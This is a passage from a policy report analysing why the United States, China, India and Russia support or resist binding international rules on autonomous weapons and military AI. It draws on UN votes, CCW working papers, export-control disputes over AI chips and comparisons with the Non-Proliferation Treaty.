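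The claim that existing law needs no new prohibitions is an argument against any text with new bans, even a voluntary one, but not against a protocol that only restates and explains the law. The arguments about slow revision and separate regimes apply to every binding text, whatever it contains.

The December 2025 draft shows how much the legal form matters. The CCW GGE on LAWS used "should" for the measures on legal review and modified weapons, and listed them as additions to states' legal obligations. Much of the text was therefore already written as guidance, but the United States still wanted the whole instrument to be non-binding.

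The United States could test its position by offering the 2023 draft articles as a protocol. It maintains that they only describe duties it already has, and if that is right, ratifying them would add no new ones. But even if American diplomats wrote the whole text, ratification would require the consent of two-thirds of the Senate and would give other governments an agreed text to cite against American forces.

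## What does China want from an accord, and what does it reject?

Unlike the United States, China says it would accept a legally binding ban on some autonomous weapons. But it abstained on the General Assembly's resolutions about these weapons in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and it declined to endorse the REAIM texts of 2024 and 2026. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because China supports only a narrow ban, negotiated by consensus in the CCW, and wants each state to decide how to regulate everything else. The resolutions and the summit texts came from forums where China had no veto, and the resolutions of 2025 and 2026 anticipated negotiations before governments had agreed on what a treaty would cover.

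### A binding ban, on conditions

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) gives the most detailed version of the proposal. China proposed to ban only weapons that have all five characteristics it listed, including that nobody can stop the weapon and that it kills indiscriminately. It suggested as a model the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which the parties adopted in 1995, before armies had widely fielded such weapons. The protocol bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but not rangefinders that blind someone by accident. In August 2026, China similarly asked to limit the Geneva text to systems designed mainly to kill people.

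China rejected anything much broader. It argued in the same paper that a weapon with some autonomous functions is not necessarily indiscriminate, so "general prohibitions or restrictions" could weaken countries' legitimate defences and even their right to use the technology peacefully. Under its proposal, weapons that people control and can suspend would stay legal, and each country would choose its own rules for them. Governments would compare methods through case studies and workshops. One state could then let a munition search for targets for half an hour and another for twelve hours without either breaking a common rule.

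China's support for a treaty also depends on timing. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Gerald Mako, Lieber Institute, 2026) quotes a 2024 Chinese statement that supported a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe". China repeated the point at the General Assembly in October 2025 and said governments first had to agree on a working characterisation of the weapons and on the scope of the rules. They met part of this condition in September 2026, when the expert group adopted a characterisation with China's consent. They have not yet settled the scope, including which of the weapons to ban. China abstained again in October, but by November it was at least open to a new protocol, according to Antena 3.

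China has called for binding law more directly in other fields than on military AI. In the white paper on arms control that its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in November 2025, China called for a binding treaty against weapons in outer space, for which it and Russia submitted a draft in 2008, and a binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention with an effective system of verification. On military AI, it asked only for "a governance framework based on broad consensus". In a working paper for the CCW parties the same month, China (2025) hoped for substantive progress on autonomous weapons as soon as possible but did not repeat the offer of a binding instrument.

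### Why China abstains and declines to sign

In its November 2025 working paper, China called the CCW the "most appropriate forum" for autonomous weapons and stressed consensus. This preference makes sense because consensus gives China a veto that it lacks in the General Assembly. By abstaining there, it avoids both opposing more than 160 governments and accepting their wording.

China did not oppose or abstain on the Assembly's December 2025 resolution on military AI in general, which only arranged more discussion. Judging by its votes, it objects to particular texts on autonomous weapons rather than to debate at the UN. The 2025 and 2026 resolutions on autonomous weapons pointed towards a treaty of uncertain scope, which conflicts with China's condition for a binding instrument. This conflict cannot explain China's abstention in 2023, when the resolution called for a report on governments'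 views rather than negotiations. Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots attributed that abstention partly to disagreement over passages on characteristics and definitions.

China's objection to the summit texts is different and concerns who writes the rules. In its white paper, the ministry complained of "discriminatory and exclusive rules" made by "certain country blocs" and said these rules could become an excuse for sanctions against other nations. It named no bloc, and the passage also covers outer space and cyberspace. The American-led Political Declaration of 2023 fits the description best. REAIM fits it less well, because the summits are open to governments outside the Western alliances and the United States refused the 2026 text too. However, the hosts have been the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, all American allies.

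China took part in the A Coruña summit in February 2026 but declined to join its declaration. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* relays the ministry's account of remarks there by Li Chijiang, deputy head of its arms control department. Li asked governments to keep weapons under human control at all times, obey international humanitarian law and support the UN's role. The declaration contained similar principles, including human responsibility for weapons, so its content does little to explain China's refusal, and the ministry's account gives no reason for it.

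Jin Liang, a reporter for the Communist Party newspaper Beijing Daily, wrote that China considered the phrase "responsible use" too vague and feared that the declaration would entrench Western dominance in technology. Jin added that China was catching up quickly in military AI and wanted room to develop and deploy its own systems. Jin's account is not a government statement. Yet Jin also called the declaration incomplete and lacking in practical force, and such a weak text could hardly limit China's development of military AI. The fear of Western dominance makes more sense if China expects other governments to cite the declaration later, as a standard for judging its forces or a reason to impose sanctions.

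### Rules that preserve the leader's advantage

Since 2021 China has asked major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. The phrase appears in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) and in its submission to the UN secretary-general, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). Li repeated the idea in A Coruña. None of the three statements names the United States, but the Pentagon's January 2026 memo on "Military AI Dominance" describes an aim much like the one China opposes.

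Rules that apply equally to every state can preserve the lead of those already ahead. If an accord required states to test their weapons under realistic conditions before fielding them, a state with more chips, better simulators and more recent combat data could pass the tests sooner and continue as before, while a state that was behind would have to slow down. Jin's complaint that the A Coruña declaration did not balance the advantages of early movers seems to refer to effects like this.

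China has not explained what rule would solve the problem. Its papers do not define absolute advantage or propose a limit on the number of weapons or the computing power behind them. Without such a measure, no government could tell when it had gone too far. Smaller countries could make the same complaint about China, which has far more money and industry to devote to these weapons than most of them do.

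### Use and development

At the end of 2021, Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries that had called for new law to ban or restrict autonomous weapons. It included China, with the qualification "on use only". A ban on use forbids armies to fire a weapon but still lets countries design, test and build it.

China's own papers are less explicit. In 2022 China proposed a legal instrument to "prohibit such weapons systems", without specifying whether that included developing them. It asked countries to show "self-restraint" in research, which is not a duty to other states. In its 2025 submission it called for measures against risk that would not hinder innovation. The blinding-laser protocol would suit this position well as a model, because it bans using and transferring the lasers but not developing or producing them.

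One practical reason to ban only the use of autonomous weapons is that much of the research behind them also serves delivery robots or driver assistance, so a ban on development might require inspectors to examine civilian laboratories. The best argument against a use-only ban is the history of chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war, but several states went on to build large stockpiles, and no treaty banned their development and production until 1993. An army that has a tested weapon in storage can break a ban on its use within days. Its rivals know this, so they have a reason to build their own.

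The September 2026 elements are a weak test of China's position on this point because they reportedly no longer refer to the weapons' design and development. That change suits China, but press accounts of the talks do not mention China asking for it.

### Chips and the right to peaceful uses

China wants countries to be able to buy chips, models and other technology with both civilian and military uses. In the 2021 position paper, the ministry asked governments not to define national security too broadly and to remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology. In the white paper, it opposed sanctions imposed on the pretext of security and the use of export controls "as a tool for decoupling", meaning the separation of one economy from another.

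Chinese officials seldom name the United States in these documents. Xiao Qian, a Chinese participant in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, did name it in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, written jointly with Sisson and other American and Chinese colleagues. Xiao cited tighter American controls on critical technologies, stricter screening of investment, and the Entity List, which names foreign firms that American suppliers may not freely sell to. The United States presents these as security measures, but Xiao wrote that China sees them as meant to contain its AI development, preserve American hegemony and deny China a legitimate right to technological progress.

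China took this complaint to the General Assembly in October 2021, when it and other states submitted a resolution titled "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses in the Context of International Security". The resolution affirms all states' inalienable right to the fullest possible exchange of technology, equipment and materials for peaceful purposes, and calls for an end to undue restrictions on developing countries. The Assembly adopted it that year and again at its 2022 and 2024 sessions. The ministry describes the later majorities as overwhelming but gives no figures. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen (2025), said in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate* that the resolution urges the countries concerned to lift excessive export controls and that China wants to draft guiding principles to implement it.

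The resolution's language resembles that of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the treaty affirmed their right to peaceful nuclear energy and to the fullest possible exchange of the technology. A similar AI accord would limit weapons and grant a right to buy civilian chips and software. The Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations, so they create no such right, but they let China present its dispute with the United States as a grievance it shares with developing countries.

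China accepts export controls in principle. The white paper describes China's own Export Control Law and its regulations on dual-use items, which took effect in December 2024. Both governments therefore accept that a state may refuse to sell technology for security reasons, but they disagree about which refusals are justified, and China has offered no test for deciding.

### The American reply

American officials answer that technology sold to Chinese civilians reaches the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. When the US Commerce Department introduced its main controls on AI chips in October 2022, it said China used such technology to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and improve autonomous military systems.

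There is evidence that the PLA draws on civilian AI, such as the combat vehicle that runs on a model from DeepSeek, a commercial company. This does not show that a particular American chip ended up in a weapon, but the United States has reason to worry even without such proof, because the same chips can train models for factories or for missiles.

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who contributed to the joint publication with Xiao, calls this a double problem of telling things apart. Software with military uses is likely to sit on civilian as well as military networks, and an observer can hardly tell a drone that contains AI from one that does not. Kahl was writing about arms control, but the same problem applies to trade, where a promise to use imported chips only in hospitals would be very hard to check.

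Kahl's argument supports the American fear, but it also partly supports the Chinese complaint. If nobody can separate civilian from military computing, a government can justify restricting nearly all of it, which hurts companies and universities that have nothing to do with weapons. The controls have not cut the PLA off from capable models either, since DeepSeek built its models while the controls were in force.

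The dispute matters less for the Geneva talks than its prominence in Chinese statements suggests. The September elements concern weapons and do not regulate chip sales, so China could accept a protocol based on them without losing any access. China's papers on autonomous weapons also do not make easier access a condition for a protocol. The dispute would be a more serious obstacle to an accord on all military AI, especially one that tried to stop the technology from spreading.

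### Is China sincere?

On the simplest reading, China wants the ban it describes. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, quotes a study whose researchers interviewed Chinese members of the expert group. The delegates did not consider their definition narrow. They expected rapid advances to produce weapons with no human oversight soon, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. To someone who believes that, a ban that looks empty today would have a real purpose, like the protocol on blinding lasers, which armies had hardly begun to field.

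Outside the weapons talks, Chinese leaders have also expressed fear of uncontrolled AI. In 2026, President Xi Jinping called for constant improvement of measures to "forestall loss of control", as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group worried about advanced AI. He was speaking about AI in general, so the remark is only weak evidence about what he would accept for the PLA.

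A more sceptical reading is that China uses the issue to put pressure on the United States while giving up little itself. *Behind Beijng’s proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, published by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, interpreted the 2021 position paper as an attempt to look like a responsible international player. Mako calls China's stance comfortable and nearly free of risk. As long as the United States votes against resolutions and China abstains, China appears more cooperative without having changed any of its weapons.

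But the proposed ban would barely constrain American forces, because a weapon that nobody can stop and that kills regardless of the target would already violate the Pentagon's directive. China's condition that people must be able to suspend a weapon at any time would constrain them more, especially in their use of drones far from home. The sceptical reading would be more convincing if China demanded that condition as a binding rule for everyone, which it has not yet done.

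A third reading is that China is buying time. Mako expects China to keep saying that conditions are not yet ripe while it protects the PLA's plans for AI, and Jin's remark about catching up supports this reading. In remarks reported by Fudan University, Shen called the military use of AI an irreversible trend. The ministry wrote in its white paper that China will not join an AI arms race but is building AI into its armed forces in line with global military trends.

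China's conduct in 2026 does not fully fit this reading. Mako predicted in March that China's position would not change much. But in August China proposed a less extreme definition than its five criteria, and in September it accepted an even broader text. According to most accounts, Russia forced the last cuts to the mandate in November. China might have been willing to negotiate a protocol, or it might have let Russia do the blocking. Its public behaviour would have looked much the same either way.

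These readings are compatible. Diplomats may sincerely want a ban on uncontrollable weapons while officers want time to develop controllable ones, and the narrow definition satisfies both. Future events could still show which motive is strongest. The predictions in the table are inferences.

| Event | If China sincerely wants a narrow ban | If it mainly wants to constrain the United States | If it is delaying while the PLA catches up |
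|---|---|---|---|
| The experts agree which weapons to ban | It supports a protocol | It supports a protocol that costs the United States more than the PLA | It adds a new condition |
| Governments propose a binding duty to keep weapons stoppable | It accepts, since this is its own condition | It accepts if its forces can comply more easily | It asks to leave the matter to each state |
| The United States drops its objection to a binding text | Its support continues | Its support depends on what the United States would give up | It has to find a reason to postpone |
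| The PLA closes the gap with American forces | Little changes | Little changes | It becomes readier to sign |

The duty to keep weapons stoppable would be the most useful test, because China has already endorsed the idea and governments can propose it in the expert group in 2027. A public order to PLA commanders, or information on how China reviews the legality of new weapons, would be stronger evidence than any speech in Geneva. Mako notes that China must carry out these reviews as a party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, but that it discloses very little about them.

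### What Chinese scholars have proposed

Xiao wrote in a joint publication that came out of talks the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened since October 2019. These are "Track II" talks, meaning that the participants do not speak for their governments and can discuss measures that officials have not approved.

The American scholar Melanie Sisson began the exchange by proposing how to decide which dangers to address first. The usual method is to multiply the probability of an accident by its seriousness, but nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of a crisis set off by military AI. Governments could instead count the foreseeable scenarios for each kind of system, or start with the systems closest to deployment.

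Sun Chenghao, another Chinese participant, preferred to start with systems near deployment while watching for less mature technology that might suddenly come into use. Sun proposed that militaries keep detailed logs of AI failures, such as a drone that picks the wrong target, so that investigators could separate faults in the model from unexpected outside causes. People would have to approve or supervise the identification of targets in lethal operations. Reconnaissance and supply systems could gradually move away from constant human control, as long as people could trace their actions afterwards.

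Sun went further than Chinese diplomats have in public by arguing that human control must be "demonstrable". A government's assertion of control is not enough, Sun argued, because in many systems humans give formal approval but have little chance to intervene. If China adopted that standard, it would have to show other governments something about how its commanders use these weapons, which it has so far avoided.

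Sun also wanted the two countries to agree on which military uses of AI are off limits, give advance notice of deployments, report on operations afterwards and rehearse crises together. Binding law could follow once these steps had built some trust. Kahl suggested that the two countries notify each other of exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems. Kahl also suggested a mutual pledge that a person must authorise any use of weapons when American and Chinese forces meet in peacetime, for instance when fighter jets intercept a patrol aircraft. The pledge would cover every weapon in such an encounter, so the two governments would not first have to agree on what counts as autonomous.

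Xiao connected these measures to the dispute over technology, arguing that each country should state which areas are too sensitive for cooperation and then stop adding to the list. They could work together on the rest, beginning with safety principles and help for developing countries. The United States would have to commit to fixed limits on its export controls while the technology is still changing, and trust that what it continued to sell would not strengthen the PLA.

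## Why does India resist binding rules, and how does access to technology matter?

Like China, India complains that security controls can cut developing countries off from civilian technology, but India's complaint predates the dispute over chips by decades. India is the only one of the four powers whose votes have moved towards the majority since 2023, though it still wants each government to carry out any rules in its own way.

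### How India explains its votes

India opposed the General Assembly committee's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, abstained in 2024 and voted in favour in November 2025. Explaining the last vote, India (2025) acknowledged that the sponsors had tried to accommodate its concerns, but did not list them. A year earlier, India (2024) had objected to "parallel mandates and processes" outside the CCW and abstained on two paragraphs for that reason. It voted against a third paragraph because it contained contentious concepts that governments had not agreed on. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW parties to finish their own work, which probably met the objection about parallel processes.

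The 2025 text also referred to "future negotiations", so by voting for it India supported wording that the United States and Russia opposed. The vote did not commit India to a treaty. In its explanation of vote, India noted that the expert group was working without prejudging what kind of instrument would result.

The limited record for late 2026 does not show whether India voted for the October resolution or what it said at the November conference, so its September statement is the best guide to its current position.

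India has continued to object to human rights law even after it stopped opposing the resolutions. In 2023, this objection left it alone in one of the paragraph votes. It voted against the corresponding paragraph in 2024 and abstained on it in 2025, arguing each time that human rights law is not the committee's business. After voting for the 2025 resolution on military AI in general, India (2025) also said that it does not accept any human rights obligations in armed conflict.

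Which law applies can decide whether an attack is legal. Humanitarian law allows a soldier to attack a sleeping enemy fighter, while human rights law generally permits killing only when necessary to protect life. India has long deployed troops against insurgents on its own territory, where the difference would matter most, though it has not given this as a reason for its objection. A protocol limited to humanitarian law would avoid the objection.

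### What India would accept

India's recent papers treat a treaty as premature because governments have not agreed on what it would cover. In *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, Ray (2024) told the group that consensus on definitions must be its priority. He also said that India could support a politically binding instrument, in effect a voluntary one, based on the 2019 guiding principles.

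India explained its position most fully in a working paper of May 2025, *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. It supported banning the use of fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulating how forces use the others. This resembles the two-tier structure that most of the group wanted. But the ban would add little, since using such a weapon is already unlawful. Each state would carry out the regulations "in accordance with national policies and requirements".

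India also wanted to cover only weapons designed for use against people. It would exclude uncrewed vehicles, as well as weapons already in service that a person approves or supervises. Taken literally, these exclusions would leave out a munition that seeks out radars, even if India's later amendments to the Geneva text would include it.

Uncertainty about wording gives India another reason to avoid a legal duty. India (2025) warned the expert group in September 2025 that states might disagree about what "context-appropriate human control and judgment" required of weapon designers and commanders. India thinks the phrase does not require a person to stay involved while the weapon operates, and that decisions during design, programming and mission planning could be enough. Another government could argue that this reading breaks a binding protocol, but if the text were voluntary it could object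 without being able to claim a legal violation.

India prefers the CCW partly because the major military powers belong to it. The CCW also decides by consensus, which gives India a veto, as it does China. In September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, India asked for a mandate that would let states discuss how they apply the agreed elements at home and compare methods, adding that states "inhabit different security realities". The request fits India's preference for national rules, which other governments could examine but not enforce.

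India accepts binding law on other weapons. It is a party to the CCW and all five of its protocols, as India (2024) told the convention's annual meeting. In February, India (2026) told the Conference on Disarmament that it supported a binding treaty against an arms race in outer space and that voluntary measures could not replace one. Its preference for voluntary rules on military AI therefore does not extend to all weapons. One possible explanation is that India can already destroy satellites, having hit one of its own with a missile in 2019, but is still developing its military AI.

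### Two classes of state

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows nuclear weapons only to the five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party must give up such weapons and accept inspection of its nuclear material. India, which first tested a device in 1974, ten years after China, never joined. It has long called the treaty discriminatory for basing a permanent difference in rights on a date.

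India still held this position in October 2025, when it told the First Committee that calls for non-members to join the NPT conflict with the principle that states are bound only by treaties they freely accept (India, 2025).

India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and supplier governments set up what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what they would sell and to whom. From 1992 the group generally refused major nuclear exports to states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty unless they put all their nuclear facilities under international inspection. India would not accept this because some of its facilities served its weapons programme.

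In the 1980s the United States also declined to sell India one of its fastest Cray supercomputers, fearing that it would help with weapons research. India then developed its own supercomputer, PARAM, by 1991. After India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the United States imposed sanctions and restricted sales to scores of Indian laboratories and companies. It lifted most of the sanctions in 2001, but kept some Indian space and defence research bodies on its restricted list until 2011.

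The change began with a nuclear agreement that India and the United States announced in 2005. India separated its civilian reactors from its military programme and opened the civilian ones to inspection. In return, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India in 2008 from the rule against major nuclear exports. India later joined the other three main export-control groups, whose members agree on common lists and apply them through national law.

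| Group | What it controls | India's position |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear material, reactors and related dual-use goods | Outside, with an exemption since 2008 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles, large drones and their components | Member since 2016 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and dual-use technology, including electronics and computers | Member since 2017 |
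| Australia Group | Chemical and biological materials and equipment | Member since 2018 |

India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, but the group admits members by consensus and China has led the opposition. China, a rival that qualified as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, can therefore still keep India out.

Indian officials could draw two conclusions from this history. Other governments may write weapons controls so broadly that they affect civilian research. And a country that builds a capability despite the controls may later obtain better terms than one that gave it up. Both are reasons to delay a binding rule until India has the technology.

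### How an AI accord could repeat the pattern

In June 2026 India told a UN meeting on military AI that new rules must not entrench existing technological divides and should ensure "equitable access", NDTV reports. India did not mention the NPT in its 2025 working paper, so the comparison with that treaty is an inference from India's history, but it is possible to trace how each part of the old system might return.

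Supplier lists could follow from an ordinary duty not to help others acquire banned weapons. Exporters would have to decide which parts could go into such a weapon, and they might agree on a list of processors, cameras, navigation units and trained models. An Indian company that wanted a listed camera for a farm drone would then need a foreign licence, and an official who could not rule out military use might refuse it.

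*India and the Global LAWS Debates*, a brief from the Indian defence institute IDSA, notes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists already include robots and could affect autonomous weapons. The entry covers only robots built to handle high explosives or withstand radiation, so it would not stop the sale of an ordinary drone. But it shows how a nuclear control can extend to general industrial equipment.

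India's membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement reduces this risk, because additions to the group's control lists need consensus and India could object. But governments can also coordinate outside it. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands introduced export controls on chipmaking equipment that broadly matched American ones, without waiting for a consensus there.

Negotiators might instead set a capability threshold, with special controls on models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, or on chips above a certain speed. States that had already passed the threshold could keep what they had, while others would need permission to reach it. An American export rule of January 2025 came close to this. It gave 18 allies largely free access to advanced AI chips and put India in a middle group whose purchases it capped. It also controlled exports of the most powerful closed models,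 using a threshold of 10^26 training operations. In May 2025, before most of the rule took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it. The rule was unilateral, so it is evidence of what a supplier might want from an accord, but not of what other governments would accept.

A treaty could also exempt early developers. It might, for example, allow any autonomous weapon that a state had fielded before 2028, just as the NPT allowed nuclear weapons to states that had tested one before a set date. India would have reason to object if China had already fielded the better weapons. Yet India's own proposal would exempt supervised weapons already in use, including its own. India therefore objects less to exemptions than to a cut-off date that favours its rivals.

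The September 2026 elements contain none of these mechanisms, and they do not regulate chip sales or rank states by capability. The fear of another NPT justifies watching what negotiators add, but it is a weak reason to reject the current elements.

Like China, India objects to controls that restrict its own access to technology, but not to all controls. In a UN statement on science and technology, it called for technology transfer for peaceful purposes but said it was "imperative" to regulate transfers of dual-use goods with military applications. It also keeps its own list of restricted exports.

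### China, Pakistan and the fighting of May 2025

Apart from access to technology, India has security reasons to resist binding rules. India and China dispute a border more than 3,000 kilometres long, where a clash in June 2020 killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese. China spends more than three times as much on its armed forces and has a much larger electronics industry. If a protocol stopped both countries from developing a type of weapon that China had already tested, India would lose its chance to catch up.

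Unlike India, Pakistan wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In 2013 it became the first state to call for one, and it has pressed for a binding protocol since. Pakistan says such weapons would make it easier to go to war. It also has a smaller economy than India and would probably lose a long technological race, so a ban could serve its interests even if its concern is sincere. India does not cite Pakistan's support in its published reasons for opposing a treaty. In its working paper, however, India asks that governments be held accountable if they help terrorists use autonomous weapons. India regularly accuses Pakistan of supporting terrorism, which Pakistan denies.

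A vote on conventional weapons shows why India distrusts arms control designed for South Asia alone. On 2 November 2026, the committee approved a resolution by Pakistan and Belarus on regional limits for these weapons by 180 votes to 2, with India and Israel opposed. ETV Bharat's *India, Israel Vote Against UNGA Draft On Regional Conventional Arms Control* (2026) quotes the Indian diplomat Anmol Sher Bedi, who objected to the assumption that states' security concerns "politely stop at their regional borders". He did not name China, but a balance between India and Pakistan would leave out the stronger of India's two rivals. The resolution also gave states with larger military capabilities a "special responsibility", which in South Asia would fall on India.

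India was less isolated on the resolution's central paragraph. Indian officials quoted in Indian Defense News' *180–2* (2026) said that the United States voted against that paragraph, while Russia, most EU members and nearly 50 other countries abstained. Although the resolution did not concern AI, it suggests that India would prefer a global accord that binds China over a regional one with Pakistan.

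The fighting of May 2025 made drones a more urgent concern for India and Pakistan. On 7 May, India struck sites in Pakistan, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Both sides sent large numbers of drones across the border before a ceasefire on 10 May. India said Pakistan used 300 to 400 drones against 36 places in a single night, and Pakistan said it shot down dozens of Indian drones.

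India's drones included the Israeli-made Harop, a loitering munition that can home in on a radar's signals or follow an operator's commands. India said it had destroyed an air-defence radar at Lahore. Public accounts do not establish that any drone chose its target without human input, so the fighting is only indirect evidence of a need for autonomous weapons. It is better evidence of a need for automated defence, since gunners would struggle to select and track hundreds of small drones by hand. A broad rule requiring a person to approve every shot would restrict such defences, while a ban on weapons that target people would not. This seems the best explanation for India's wish to exclude supervised weapons.

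### The framework for trustworthy AI

India offers its domestic rules as a starting point for international ones. Its armed forces' 2024 framework, *Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, sets out five principles for evaluators to judge each system by.

For software that recognises vehicles from a drone, reliability would mean getting the same answer in dust or poor light, and robustness would mean coping with an enemy's decoys. Security would mean preventing an intruder from altering the model. Transparency would mean that an evaluator could see how the software reached its answer, and fairness would mean that it made no more mistakes about one group of people than another. Privacy would matter most if the drone also collected images of civilians.

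India presented the framework at a side event in Geneva in June 2026 and said it could inform wider international discussions. In its February speech, India called the principles a foundation for discussing how to regulate military AI. It did not specify what result a system must achieve, who can stop a system that fails, or whether a commander may use a failed system anyway. Without those details, other states cannot tell whether the framework restrains Indian forces or mainly advises them. A system could also pass every test and still strike a target that looked lawful just as civilians arrived.

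The May 2025 working paper is more concrete about safeguards. India listed built-in fail-safes, automatic deactivation, testing and certification, training for commanders, and periodic technical reviews, all of them voluntary. India argues that technology developed by national industries is hard for governments to regulate together, so rules should be flexible and respect national and industrial priorities. IDSA similarly describes India as a champion of flexible, voluntary commitments. Such commitments may suit technical standards, which need frequent revision, but a simple requirement to include a means of deactivation would not go out of date as quickly.

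### Would the usual replies satisfy India?

An accord that imposed equal duties on every party would answer India's objection to legal discrimination. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows no state to keep chemical weapons. India joined, declared a stockpile and finished destroying it in 2009. This suggests that India will give up a weapon if China and Pakistan must do the same, at least when the weapon has limited military value.

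Equal duties are not always enough to win India's support for a treaty. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines imposes the same duties on all its parties, but India has not joined and abstains on the yearly resolution supporting it. India says that mines have a legitimate defensive role for countries with long borders until affordable alternatives can replace them. It might say the same about autonomous weapons. Equal duties would remove the complaint that a treaty creates two classes of state, but not the military objection or the advantage of a state that had already developed better weapons.

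A clause protecting civilian use and transfer would address India's concern about access more directly. Experience with earlier treaties suggests a general promise would achieve little. The NPT recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits parties from maintaining restrictions on chemical trade that are incompatible with it. Suppliers kept their export-control groups anyway, arguing that the controls served the treaties' aims.

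A stronger clause could require a government to give reasons for refusing a civilian export and let the buyer appeal to a panel. It could also forbid parties to cite the accord as grounds for a refusal. That would prevent the accord from creating new barriers, but the clause would meet India's objection only in part, because the United States could still restrict chips under its own security laws. India might not want an unlimited right to buy, though, because Pakistan would have the same right.

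Limits on use fit India's stated position best. Its working paper asks for rules on "the use and effects of the system" rather than its components. A rule that a munition must deactivate after an hour, for example, gives nobody a reason to restrict sales of the processor inside it. India could accept limits on where and how commanders use weapons while still developing them and buying parts. Takshashila's *Revisiting Arms Control Paradigms* (2025) treats non-proliferation treaties, limits on use and outright bans as separate models for these weapons, and notes that AI's civilian uses make monitoring difficult. Under the non-proliferation model, that difficulty tends to lead to wider trade controls, which India fears most.

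A limit on use would also let rivals keep their weapons. India would have to plan for China or Pakistan breaking the rule in a war, so the limit would do less for its security than a ban that everyone obeyed.

India has nevertheless accepted such a bargain before, in the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which restricts how armies use mines without banning them all. The protocol requires anti-personnel mines to be detectable, and those laid outside marked and guarded areas must destroy or deactivate themselves. India has stopped producing undetectable mines and made its existing stock detectable. Automatic deactivation is already a legal requirement for some Indian mines, but India's working paper lists it as a voluntary safeguard for autonomous weapons. A protocol on autonomous weapons that made this safeguard mandatory, did not restrict civilian trade and bound China equally would meet most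 of India's published objections.

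## Why does Russia oppose new rules?

Russia has opposed new rules on autonomous weapons more consistently than the United States, China or India. It has voted against every General Assembly resolution on them since 2023. At the Review Conference in November 2026, it rejected the word "negotiate" even after the other governments had dropped the promise of a binding text. Its published objections mostly concern law and procedure, and they have changed little during the war in Ukraine, where its forces rely heavily on drones.

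### The case in Russia's papers

Russia set out its arguments most fully in a 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general. It argued that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and already restricts them enough, because commanders may not use them indiscriminately or against civilians and must weigh the damage against military need. The official who gives a weapon its mission and orders its use, it said, is responsible for the result. Russia saw no convincing reason to adapt this law and considered even talks on "rules of behaviour" premature.

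Russia relies in particular on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Russia stresses that the article prescribes no method and does not oblige a state to publish the results. It opposes a common procedure for these reviews but would exchange experience voluntarily. Other governments would therefore have to take Russia's word that it had reviewed a new drone properly.

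Russia's second argument is that governments cannot regulate weapons that do not yet exist. In a 2017 paper for the expert group, it called the lack of working examples the main problem in the discussion. More recently it has put the point differently, saying in a June 2026 paper on military AI in general that it was premature to discuss prohibitions before states agree on basic terms, including "AI" itself (Russian Federation, 2026). In September 2026 it rejected "preventive" restrictions, according to a United Nations transcript.

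Russia has accepted a preventive ban before, as a party to the CCW protocol on blinding lasers. It could reply that a blinding laser is a single type of device, whereas many kinds of weapon can be autonomous. But Russia also said in 2024 that autonomous weapons can outperform human operators and make fewer errors. If governments know enough about these weapons to make such claims, they can start discussing limits. They can also work from the shared characterisation that the expert group adopted in September.

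Russia also wants to protect civilian research. In 2024 it asked that no definition undermine work on peaceful robotics and AI, and in June 2026 it opposed "discriminatory export control mechanisms". Western sanctions on chips give Russia its own reason to raise export controls. The September elements pose little threat to research because they concern only weapons. An accord on all military AI would be harder to separate from civilian work, and Russia has proposed that governments discuss how to separate the two.

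### Control in a form each state chooses

Russia accepts that people should control autonomous weapons. In its 2024 submission, it said a human operator or an "upper-level control system" should be able to intervene and deactivate a weapon. It did not say whether that system must include a person, so one machine could perhaps supervise another.

It also listed methods of control that do not require anyone to watch an attack, such as reliable design, realistic testing, trained operators, limits on targets, area and duration, and checks on how factories make components. Some of these would help, but Russia wants each state to choose its own methods and limits, so a state could test a munition carefully, let it search a whole province and still claim to have kept control.

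Russia's position on reliability has the same result. In a June paper, Russia called "reliability, explainability and traceability" subjective categories with no place in the talks, yet it put reliability first among its own methods of control. The two statements are compatible only if Russian engineers and officers judge reliability for themselves and other governments cannot hold them to a standard.

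Russia argues that machines could avoid mistakes caused by an operator's mental state or "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". Prejudice can lead a soldier to attack the wrong person. But Russia does not say what would replace the conscience that can stop a soldier from carrying out an unlawful order.

### What the insistence on consensus protects

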